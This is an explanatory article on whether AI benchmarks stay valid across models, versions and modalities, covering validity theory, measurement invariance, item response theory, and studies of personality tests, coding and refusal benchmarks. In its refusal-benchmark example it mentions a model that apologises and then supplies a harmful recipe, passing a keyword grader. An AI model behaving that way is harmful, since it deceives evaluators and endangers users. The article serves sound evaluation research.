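# Does a benchmark stay valid across AI models, versions and input types?

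## What makes a benchmark valid, and why does that depend on the model?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a way of scoring the answers, that people use to learn what AI systems can do or how they behave. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems from 2021, is a well-known example. A language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) writes a short answer to each problem, and a script compares each answer with the stored solution. The model's score is the share of answers that match.

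A score on a set of word problems matters mainly because readers take it as a sign of something wider, such as mathematical reasoning. Psychologists use the term "construct" for the ability or tendency that a test's developers want to measure. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score for a stated use. The difficulty is that developers collect their evidence on one year's models, and other people then run the same test on later models with different training, different habits of wording and sometimes a different form of input.

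### A property of the test, or of what people conclude from it?

Whether a benchmark is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from its results. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made this point about tests in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) considers two claims that someone might base on a system solving 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. One is that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, and the other is that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The result gives fair support to the first claim but little to the second.

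Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, built a procedure on this idea. Whoever proposes a reading writes out the inferences that lead from the raw answers to the conclusion, states the assumptions behind each, and then checks whether they are plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer that covers Kane's framework, includes three of these inferences:

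- **Scoring:** the recorded mark captures what mattered in the performance.
- **Generalization:** the total reflects performance across the whole domain, beyond the items that happen to be in the test.
- **Extrapolation:** performance in the test reflects performance in real life.

For GSM8K to be valid, the scoring script has to recognise right answers, the chosen problems have to represent grade-school maths problems in general, and a model that solves them has to be of some use to a pupil. Whether each condition holds depends partly on the model being tested. For example, a script that looks for the answer on the last line works only for models that put it there.

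*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejected this whole approach. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. That makes validity a fact about the test. As Hathcoat (2013) explains in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, a test could then be valid although nobody has any evidence for it, or invalid although the evidence looks strong. Whether a university should use a test for admissions becomes a separate question. Because the attribute must exist, someone who doubts that "critical thinking" names anything real must deny that any test of it is valid.

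Salaudeen and colleagues side with the broader view because people act on benchmark scores. They note that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. The broader view seems right for AI, where it is still unclear which attributes models have. But when the test-taker changes, Borsboom's causal condition gives us a more useful question, which is whether the same ability still produces the score by the same route. Hathcoat observes that the central issue on this account is whether the causal relation stays the same across conditions and populations. This is close to what psychometricians (specialists in mental testing) call measurement invariance. The two views can be used together, since a follower of Kane can adopt "differences in this ability cause differences in this score" as the interpretation to defend.

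### What goes into a score

Five things together produce a benchmark score. The snapshot is one fixed, dated release of a model. The items are the individual questions or tasks. The harness is the software around the model during the test, including prompts, tools, memory handling and limits. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output passes, and the scoring rule turns those verdicts into a number. With the plain average as scoring rule, the score of a snapshot *m* on items *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is

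S(*m*) = (1/*n*) × [ g(*x*₁, h(*m*, *x*₁)) + … + g(*x*ₙ, h(*m*, *x*ₙ)) ]

Here h(*m*, *x*) is snapshot *m*'s output on item *x* inside harness h, and the grader g gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. People usually report the result as "the model scores 75%", which leaves out everything except *m*.

Even careful researchers have to make choices that affect benchmark scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Where a script checked answers by exact match, they instructed the models to reply in a fixed form, such as only a number, so that the script could score as many replies as possible. This is sensible, but it means that a model's score depends partly on how well it follows formatting instructions.

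Developers fit each part of a benchmark to the models they have available. For example, a hypothetical team wants to measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and it has three chat models to test.

| Part | What the team does | How a later model upsets it |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Tests the current releases and reports them under their product names | The company replaces the model behind the name, and the published score no longer describes what users get |
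| Items | Drafts 1,000 harmful requests and keeps 200 that at least one of the three models answered | The later model has other weak spots, which the 200 requests miss |
| Harness | Sends one message, allows no tools, cuts replies off at 300 words | The later model reasons at length first and reaches the limit before it has refused or complied |
| Grader | Counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "I'm sorry" or "I can't", because all three models refuse in those words | The later model declines in other words, or apologises and then complies |
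| Scoring rule | Takes one reply per request and reports the share of refusals | The later model refuses on some attempts and complies on others, so one reply says little |

Suppose one of the three models refuses 180 of the 200 requests, always with the stock apology, and scores 90%. Its successor refuses 190 but leaves the apology out of 40 of those refusals, and none of its ten harmful replies contains it. The script therefore counts 150 refusals, and the score drops to 75% even though the actual refusal rate rose to 95%.

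If the items are treated as independent draws, a gap of fifteen points is about four standard errors, so chance does not explain it. A significance test would confirm that the score had really fallen, but would not correct the wrong conclusion about why. A score can move because the model changed in the respect that the construct describes, or because the test now measures something else, in this case a habit of apologising. Both happened here, in opposite directions, and someone has to read the replies to separate them because the two percentages alone are not enough. The opposite error is arguably worse. A model that apologises and then supplies the recipe passes, so the score can hold steady while behaviour deteriorates.

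### Another model, another version, another modality

Moving a test to another model, such as one from a different company, nominally changes only the model snapshot. The risk comes from anything the developers tuned to the earlier models, as in the table above.

People ask finer questions about a new version of a model than about a different model, such as whether last month's update made the model a little more willing to help with something dangerous. These questions can be hard to answer with a benchmark, even if the new version keeps much of the old one's style. Hathcoat relays a warning from Borsboom's work that applies by analogy. Differences in extraversion between people may explain why their answers differ, yet each person's extraversion may be constant, and then it cannot explain changes in that person's answers. Similarly, a benchmark that separates fifty models well may not track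 what changed between two releases of one of them. The version can also change while the model name stays the same, so users may not know to retest.

Changing the modality, or form, of the input or output (text, image, speech or video) changes the test items themselves. Someone must record a text question as speech, for example, or turn it into an image. If the output form changes too, the old grader may not be able to read it. The result is strictly a new test, and the claim that it measures the same construct as the old one needs its own evidence.

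### Three mismatches, and how developers guard against them

A distribution mismatch is a difference between the inputs or outputs used to validate a test or grader and those it is now applied to. It can arise between the items and real use, between the items and the models developers built them around, or between the answers used to check a grader and the answers it now grades. A single model change can cause all three. The first calls for new items, the second for a new selection of items, and the third for a new check of the grader.

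*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how benchmark developers deal with such problems. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and recorded how each paper defined its construct, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

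Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe, appeared in 40.7% of benchmarks, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks. Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show why this mismatch with real use matters. AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them therefore would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle.

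The reviewers did not record how often developers select items against particular models, as the invented team did, but their figures on where items come from offer indirect evidence. Developers reused data from existing benchmarks in 42.6% of cases and generated items with language models in 31.2%, and both kinds of item may carry traces of older systems. Items from human exams were designed for people. Such exams rarely repeat a question in several phrasings, but small changes in wording are known to affect language models.

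Of the benchmarks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching to grade answers, and 17.1% on a language model as judge. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers validate any automatic reading of answers for accuracy, consistency and bias. Such a check covers only the outputs that existed at the time, so a grader can become unreliable on later outputs even if its code hasn't changed.

They also found that most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, though roughly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. So even for the original models, papers often gave weak support for the claims they based on scores.

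These numbers have limits. One main reviewer coded each paper, and on the 46 papers that two people read, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The review left out benchmarks that need audio or video, and those that companies release without peer review. It also examined only papers and did not rerun the tests on later models, so we cannot learn from it how often a reading fails to carry over. The closest it comes is a worked example on GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues judge generally valid for grade-school mathematics and less clearly so for "logical reasoning". They add that contamination, the presence of test items or near copies in a model's training data, has probably helped raise scores over the years. The support for the reading weakened because the models changed, even though the items stayed the same.

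### Which kinds of evidence have to carry over

Salaudeen and colleagues divide validity into five kinds, four of which bear directly on transfer. (The fifth, consequential validity, concerns the effects of using the test.)

External validity means that a result holds across settings, populations and times. Risks to it include validation on a narrow population and performance that shifts over time, which can be investigated with transfer tests and comparisons between populations. For a benchmark, the population is a set of models, and three chat models from one year are a narrow population. Content validity means that the items cover the relevant cases. A benchmark can lose it when a system gains abilities or input types that the developers did not have in mind. Criterion validity means that scores agree with an outside standard or predict an outcome. If someone established that link on older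 models, we still don't know how strong it is on newer ones. Construct validity means that the test captures the intended construct and nothing else.

How much evidence of validity is needed depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as an example. Claiming that a system answers questions of that kind accurately mainly requires showing content and external validity. Claiming that it has a general ability to reason requires all five kinds of validity, and the original GPQA paper doesn't provide enough evidence for that. They also stress that a valid claim can become invalid later, so validity has to be rechecked over time.

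Desai and colleagues studied construct validity across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept that developers said they were measuring, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models alike. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Among capability benchmarks, those for different concepts often agreed as closely as those for the same concept, which makes it doubtful that "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure separate abilities. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the format of the score, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. BBQ-accuracy, which developers use to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

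Weak agreement does not prove that any one of these tests is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks may define a concept differently and both be defensible, and that there is hardly any validated standard to check them against. But refusal was among the safety concepts they studied. If two refusal tests can disagree about which of today's models refuses more, then "does the refusal score still hold for the new model?" is too vague to answer. Whoever asks it has to say first which requests and which kind of refusal they mean.

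## How can one tell whether a test measures the same thing in different models?

Personality questionnaires contain statements that point in opposite directions. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" should disagree with "I keep my cool", because both concern neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Psychologists call the first statement forward-keyed and the second reverse-keyed. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models and compared the results with answers from 20,993 people. They averaged each respondent's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers separately, then correlated the two averages across respondents. For the five traits in the questionnaire, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 among people and between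 +0.61 and +0.81 among the models.

So the models that agreed more with statements about worrying also agreed more with statements about staying calm. To explain this, Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

x*ᵢⱼ* = m + k*ⱼ*(θ*ᵢ* − m) + β*ᵢ* + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the respondent's trait, k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and β is a response bias, a lean towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. The trait moves the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction, so their covariance equals the variance of β minus the variance of θ. If their correlation ρ is positive, respondents differ more in bias than in the trait. The share of variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, which for neuroticism gives 9% in people (ρ = −0.82) and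 84% in models (ρ = +0.68).

The usual scoring method hides the problem. If a model answers "4" to every statement on a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer flips its answers to the reverse-keyed statements to 2. With equal numbers of both kinds of statement, the average is 3, which looks like an ordinary person's score. Five of the 56 models did give the same number throughout, but the correlations were still positive without them, from +0.55 to +0.74.

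The share of variance due to bias also depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait. If developers train all their models to be calm and agreeable, the models will hardly differ in that trait, and even a modest bias will account for most of the variance. Meyer and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the bias. Across personality and risk tests, it averaged 0.48 in open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and 0.23 in ten proprietary ones, against 0.09 for the average human profile. On the personality questionnaire, the proprietary models matched the median person on two of the five traits.

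### Three levels of sameness

A test has measurement invariance between two groups if it relates to its construct in the same way in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against giving human tests to AI systems, use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993. Among test-takers with the same true level θ, the distribution of answers X must not depend on the group g:

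P(X | θ, g) = P(X | θ)

Nobody can observe θ directly, so researchers check this through a model of each item, for example

X*ᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ*θ + noise

The intercept α is the expected answer when θ is zero, and the loading λ is how much the expected answer changes when θ rises by one unit. Researchers estimate both in each group and check which match across groups. Agreement has three levels, and each permits more kinds of comparison than the one before.

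| Level | What the groups have in common | What one may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items go with the same underlying factors | Only the structure, such as whether both groups have separate factors for mathematics and language |
| Metric | The loadings λ too | Differences and relationships inside each group, such as whether extra size helps as much in one model family as in another |
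| Scalar | The intercepts α too | Average levels between groups, such as whether one developer's models refuse more than another's |

Thermometers are a simple analogy. A Fahrenheit and a Celsius thermometer both respond to heat, but their degrees differ in size. Celsius and Kelvin have degrees of the same size and different zero points, so a rise of ten degrees means the same on both while a reading of 20 does not. A leaderboard that ranks models from many developers by the strength of some ability compares levels, so that reading needs scalar invariance. (Meredith's definition is stricter still, since the noise must match too.)

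The questionnaire in the opening example fails before anyone gets to loadings of equal size, because forward- and reverse-keyed items pull in opposite directions in people and in the same direction in models. Others had seen signs of this earlier. In 2023 Dorner and colleagues gave the BFI-2, another personality questionnaire, to three language models. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), they found three failures:

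- The models agreed with statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 scale points.
- The items did not fall into the five blocks that they form in people.
- The five-factor model fitted the answers badly, even where Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of how well items hang together) looked healthy.

That last failure also occurs outside personality tests. Meyer and colleagues examined 29 scales and tasks and found that, in models, the average correlation between items depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items (r = −0.95, against −0.41 in people). Alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 when nearly all items were keyed in the same direction, but fell to around zero or below when the two directions were balanced. Choices between lotteries showed the same pattern, so replacing self-descriptions with behavioural tasks does not solve the problem. Strong correlations between the items of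 a new benchmark are therefore not enough to show that the items measure a common ability or disposition.

Sühr and colleagues give two reasons why a human test may fail on a model: the test's developers calibrated its items on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the construct summarises regularities in human lives that may have no counterpart in a model. They recommend building new tests for AI systems instead. One objection is that full invariance is rare among people too. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values in language models, reports that the human survey behind such work fails scalar invariance across populations, and that several cross-cultural researchers consider the strict requirement excessive. This is a fair objection to requiring equal intercepts, but it doesn't apply to a questionnaire whose two halves change from a negative to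 a positive correlation.

Even when models are compared only with each other and not with humans, a test isn't guaranteed to measure the same thing in each. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on legal text raises its average score, though hardly anyone would conclude that its general intelligence had risen. The same average then means different things for that model and for one without the legal training.

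### Ability, difficulty and an extra term

Most benchmarks record a pass or a fail, which calls for a different item model. Item response theory (IRT) predicts success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

logit p = θ − b

In this equation p is the probability of passing, θ the model's ability and b the item's difficulty. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time, and one logit more ability takes it to 73%. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which says how steeply success rises with ability:

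logit p = a(θ − b)

Difficulty corresponds roughly to the intercept in the earlier equation, and discrimination to the loading. If an item's discrimination differs between two groups of models, metric invariance fails for that item. If only its difficulty differs, scalar invariance fails.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference between groups in success on an item that remains after matching them on ability. In the Rasch model it appears as one more term:

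logit p = θ − b + δ

The δ applies only to the suspected group on the suspected items, and is zero everywhere else. A positive δ means that this group passes these items more often than its ability, θ, predicts. If a group is better at everything, its θ is higher and δ is still zero.

δ is measured in logits (log-odds), so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting solve rate. If models solve 18% of a set of hard problems, the odds are 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, and their logarithm is −1.52. Adding a δ of 0.40 gives −1.12, which corresponds to odds of 0.33 and a solve rate of about 25%. The same δ would raise a rate of 50% to 60%, but a rate of 95% only to 97%.

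### Newer models on hard programming problems

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these tools to examine whether hard tasks relate to ability in the same way in older and newer models. It separates the two groups at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering.

Meng and colleagues first used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks and tests which of those tasks AI agents can complete. In these data, the fastest improvement seems to move from short tasks to long ones, which could suggest that the nature of progress has changed. To check this, they fitted a Rasch model in which one ability rises and the task difficulties stay fixed, and compared its predictions with the observed gains, in percentage points per year.

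| Time the task takes a person | Gain before | Gain after | Gain after, as one rising ability predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

Assuming a single ability correctly predicts which band of task lengths gains fastest and reproduces most of the shift. This is because one logit of extra ability raises a success rate of 50% by 23 points but raises a rate of 2% or 95% by only about 3. As ability grows, success rates on short tasks level off near 100% and those on long tasks start to rise from near zero, even if nothing else changes. The fit is rough, since the prediction for tasks of 1 to 4 minutes is 14 points too high. Still, we don't need a new kind of ability to explain the main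 pattern.

The longest tasks improved by 8 points a year more than predicted, which might be a real exception. METR's data cannot show whether it is, because developers ran newer models in newer harnesses. Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models solve by writing code directly from the problem statement, without tools or agent software. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy (322), medium (383) or hard (350).

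The analysis had two stages. First they estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, and froze it. Then they fitted the hard problems with

logit p = a_hard × θ + c*ᵢ* + δ × new

where c*ᵢ* is a separate constant for each problem and "new" is 1 for models released after the boundary. Because the hard problems had no part in estimating θ, a special gain on them cannot disappear into a higher ability. Meng and colleagues also fixed a_hard, the discrimination of hard problems relative to the others, at several values, since the data could not settle a_hard and δ together. When they tried to estimate both, even the sign of δ depended on where the computation started.

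Assuming equal discrimination for all problems (a_hard = 1), δ was +0.40 logits, with a 95% interval of +0.16 to +0.67 from resampling problems. With a_hard = 0.83, which the researchers consider the best estimate, δ was +0.74. The gain disappears only if hard problems discriminate about a fifth more sharply than the rest, and the researchers saw no sign of that. They present +0.40 as their main result because it is the more cautious figure.

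This is the difference between 18% and 25% calculated above. The 18% is the solve rate on hard problems for old and new models combined, so the two percentages show the size of the effect and are not before-and-after measurements. Someone who tested a new model on easy and medium problems and used older models' results to predict its success on hard ones would guess too low. Two models with equal totals, one from each period, may also have solved different mixes of easy, medium and hard problems. The finding covers short programming problems with automatic checks. It does not separate the effect of reasoning training from that of larger models or more computation per answer, which arrived in the same period.

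### One refusal score or three

The gap in LiveCodeBench requires only a modest correction to a scale that otherwise works. A safety benchmark gave worse results. Desai and colleagues had already found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models differently, so the obvious next step is to examine a single benchmark in detail.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four parts of HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, that might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, has direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It had usable results for 81 models on 398 items. Two language models judged each response, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

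If a single tendency to refuse produces the results, one number per AI model should be enough to predict which items it passes. Stewart and colleagues tested this by hiding a fifth of the responses, fitting IRT models to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. The best IRT model with one ability had a log-loss of 0.322 (lower is better), while a model with three abilities, one for each type of item, had 0.258. This raised the typical probability given to the actual response from 72% to 77%. The three-ability model predicted better in all five random splits. A model with seven abilities, one for each harm domain such as cybercrime or harassment, did about equally well (0.255), so the results rule out a single ability but don't show how many are needed.

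Copyright correlates least with the other request types. The estimated abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, and much less on whether it judges the request harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, though by less (0.278 against 0.293), so copyright isn't the whole explanation.

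Next they compared developers by sorting models into three bands of estimated ability and checking whether, within each band, OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11 passed each item equally often. They simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developers did not differ, and flagged an item only if its difference exceeded the largest difference on any item in at least 95% of the simulations. When they measured ability with a single score, they flagged 13 items. Only one remained flagged when they scored direct, contextual and copyright items separately and matched models within each type.

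Stewart and colleagues warn against concluding that the developers don't really differ and that the mixed score created the 13 flags. Suppose a test has 100 direct requests and 100 copyright requests. One developer's models typically refuse 60 of the direct requests and 90 of the copyright ones, and the other's refuse 90 and 60. Both total 150, so they look equal on the single score, and items of both types are flagged as unfair to one developer or the other. If the analyst instead matches models on their copyright score, a model that refuses 90 copyright requests is compared only with others that also refuse about 90, and the flags disappear. The developers still differ on copyright, but the matching hides the difference because the ability estimate comes from the same items being tested.

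Stewart and colleagues therefore say only that the fall from 13 to 1 is consistent with an effect of lumping items together, and that real differences between developers within a domain may remain. Either way, the separate scores are more informative for someone choosing between models. In a second comparison, closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507, yet no item showed DIF, because a difference in overall level is not DIF.

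HarmBench also resembles a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items, because refusing is always the right answer. A high score could therefore reflect either a judgement about harm or a general reluctance to answer anything. Adding harmless requests that a model ought to answer would help separate these explanations.

### Knowledge tests, in English and in translation

A single ability explains models' answers much better on knowledge tests. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to answers from 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. They then fitted a version with one ability for science and mathematics and another for everything else. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, measurably below 1, and the two-ability version predicted hidden answers slightly better. But for 83.5% of the models, the two abilities were within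 a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The exceptions tend to be models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which did better in science and mathematics.

Paquin and Jain draw a stronger conclusion, that MMLU mainly rewards retrieving facts and misleads people who need a model that reasons. Their evidence for practical harm is thin. Of the top 50 models by total score, 22% drop out of the top 50 when models are ranked on science and mathematics alone. But 22.4% drop out when the ranking uses random groups of subjects of the same size, so the loss may only reflect the use of fewer questions. Their main test compared two groups of questions in one fixed pool of models, so, as they acknowledge, it cannot prove that the score means different things in different models.

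Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, are more sceptical that benchmarks measure a single ability. They fitted the two-parameter item response model to the answers of 112 models to 3,000 questions from ten benchmarks. Many questions had a discrimination near or below zero, meaning that stronger models answered them correctly about as often as weaker ones, or less often. Within two mathematics benchmarks, models with higher overall accuracy also regularly missed questions that weaker models solved.

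The second observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because IRT predicts probabilities, so stronger models will sometimes fail where weaker ones succeed. If one model has a 73% chance on a question and another 50%, and the outcomes are independent, the weaker model alone will pass about 13% of the time. The negative discriminations are harder to dismiss, but the fit that produced them is also suspect. It predicted that practically all models would agree on 42.5% of the questions, but they did so on only 2.7%. It also assumed a single ability across ten benchmarks on subjects from medicine to social situations, which is a strong assumption. The safer reading is that one number summarises most models well on a broad knowledge test, but individual questions and specialised models can depart from it.

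A translated test may not measure the same thing as the original. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models a set of grade-school math problems in eleven languages and an MMLU-based test in seven, and fitted a separate IRT model for each language. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for chance, to measure how similarly the items ranked across languages. On the math problems, the languages agreed moderately on which items are hard (0.54) but little on which items best separate strong models from weak ones (0.19). Difficulty matched better between German and Russian (a correlation of 0.72) than between French and Telugu (0.19), and better on scientific subjects than on others. An item that separates strong from weak models in English may therefore do so poorly in Swahili, even if it is hard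 in both. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones might show more agreement.

### Few models, close relatives and the choice of anchors

These methods come from settings with thousands of unrelated test-takers. AI researchers rarely have that many, and estimates can be unstable when there are fewer models than items. Stewart and colleagues had to estimate 796 difficulty and discrimination values for HarmBench's 398 items from 81 models. With one ability, the two-parameter model predicted hidden responses much worse (0.470) than the Rasch model (0.330), although the Rasch model is just the special case with equal discriminations. A more flexible model that predicts worse has probably fitted noise or failed to find a good solution, so comparing that 0.470 with the three-ability model's 0.258 would have been misleading. Stewart and colleagues compare the three-ability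 model with the best one-ability model, which is fairer. Three abilities also predict better than one when all discriminations are equal (0.263 against 0.330).

The number of models also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Developers build many models from a few common bases and train them on overlapping data, so related models tend to miss the same items for the same reason. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 leaderboard entries represented 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of family and size. The similarity between related models does little harm to estimates of item difficulty, but it matters a great deal for claims about groups of models, because eleven models from Anthropic are in some respects more like one test-taker than eleven.

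When Meng and colleagues resampled individual models, the interval for δ ran from +0.09 to +0.60. When they resampled the eleven developer families as blocks, it ran from −0.25 to +0.73, which includes zero. Leaving out OpenAI's 18 models cut the uncorrected estimate from +0.45 to +0.15, while leaving out any other developer hardly changed it. They attribute much of that drop to the mix of models rather than to something peculiar to OpenAI, because comparisons of old and new models within the same family still gave a positive estimate. Without OpenAI, though, that estimate was weak and its interval included zero. The gain on hard problems is therefore reasonably secure for the models they studied, but much less so for models from developers outside the sample.

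Comparing two groups of models also requires anchors, which are items the analyst assumes work the same way in both groups. In the Rasch equation, the predicted pass rate depends only on θ − b, the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If every item became one logit easier for newer models with no change in their ability, the predicted pass rates would be the same as if their ability had risen by one logit and the items had not changed. The analyst cannot distinguish these cases from the data alone, and so has to hold some items fixed and measure the others against them.

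The choice of anchor items can change the size of the result. Meng and colleagues got +0.72 when they estimated ability from easy problems alone and +0.32 from medium problems alone, before a small correction for bias. Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. This is sensible if most items still measure the same thing after translation. But if a poor translation makes all items harder by the same amount, their ranks don't change, and the added difficulty would appear as lower ability in that language.

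A test can therefore pass every check for DIF and still have stopped measuring what its developers intended. If a model has seen all the items in training and gains equally on each, its estimated ability rises and no item looks suspicious. If a grader overlooks refusals equally often on every kind of request, the estimate falls instead, again without any item looking suspicious. Detecting such changes requires evidence from outside the test, such as new items, a check of the actual replies, or performance on real tasks.

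Checking this is hardest for a single new model, because there is no second group to compare. An analyst can still estimate the model's ability from one part of the test and see whether it does about as well as expected on the rest. If it does not, there is reason to distrust the total score. But from one model, the analyst cannot tell whether the mismatch is peculiar to that model's training or part of a pattern that its successors will share.

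## Do scores and rankings survive a change of test questions?

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks in which a model names the object in a picture. Researchers had compared models on the same test images for years, so published accuracies might partly reflect tuning to those images. The team followed the original procedures for collecting images as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models ranked in largely the same order.

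A model that was one point better on the old images was typically more than one point better on the new ones, so the highest-scoring models tended to lose the least. They should have lost the most if years of tuning had merely fitted models to the old test. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. This result is the best case for trusting benchmarks after the questions change, although it supports the rankings much more than the scores.

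*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found the same regularity under larger changes, such as new satellite images or photographs from other wildlife cameras. When each model's accuracy on familiar data was plotted against its accuracy on unfamiliar data, with both axes rescaled, most models lay close to a straight line. The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data.

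### Do language models keep their order?

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tried a mild version of this experiment on text. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini reword each one five times, and gave the reworded questions to 34 language models. They kept the answer options and their order the same. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models remained fairly stable, as with the rebuilt image tests.

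Part of that stability comes from the choice of models, whose average scores on the original questions ranged from 24%, about what guessing gives, to 87%. Six models near the bottom had almost identical scores on every benchmark, which suggests that they gave the same option number each time. Rewording is unlikely to lift any of them above a model that scores 80%. But someone choosing among the top five, which averaged between 83% and 87%, needs the ranking to hold among models only a few points apart.

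*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) offers a second comparison, from a competition for AI agents with a public and a private test. On the planning track, private scores averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones, but the two rankings correlated. The execution track had only 13 entries, and the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.64 to +0.45, which is too wide to show whether the order held.

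Rankings can also agree across tests with entirely different questions. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared the rankings of 29 models on tests written in a local language and on a translation of MMLU into that language. The highest agreement was 0.89 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, about 94% of pairs of models came in the same order on both tests. On the three local tests with the highest agreement, the same five models ranked highest.

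The paper warns against taking this as proof that the translated test can replace the local one. Strong models do well on most tests, so two tests of quite different abilities may still rank models alike. When the tests differ more in kind, agreement is often weak:

- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared the accuracy rankings of 14 models on several reasoning benchmarks. GSM8K agreed well with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles (a rank correlation of 0.78), but much less with ProofWriter, which tests deduction from stated rules (0.30). The interval for the second figure ran from −0.36 to 0.71.
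- *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on commonsense benchmarks with rankings on practical tasks. Models typically moved six or seven places, and the two top threes had little overlap.

### What carries over besides general strength?

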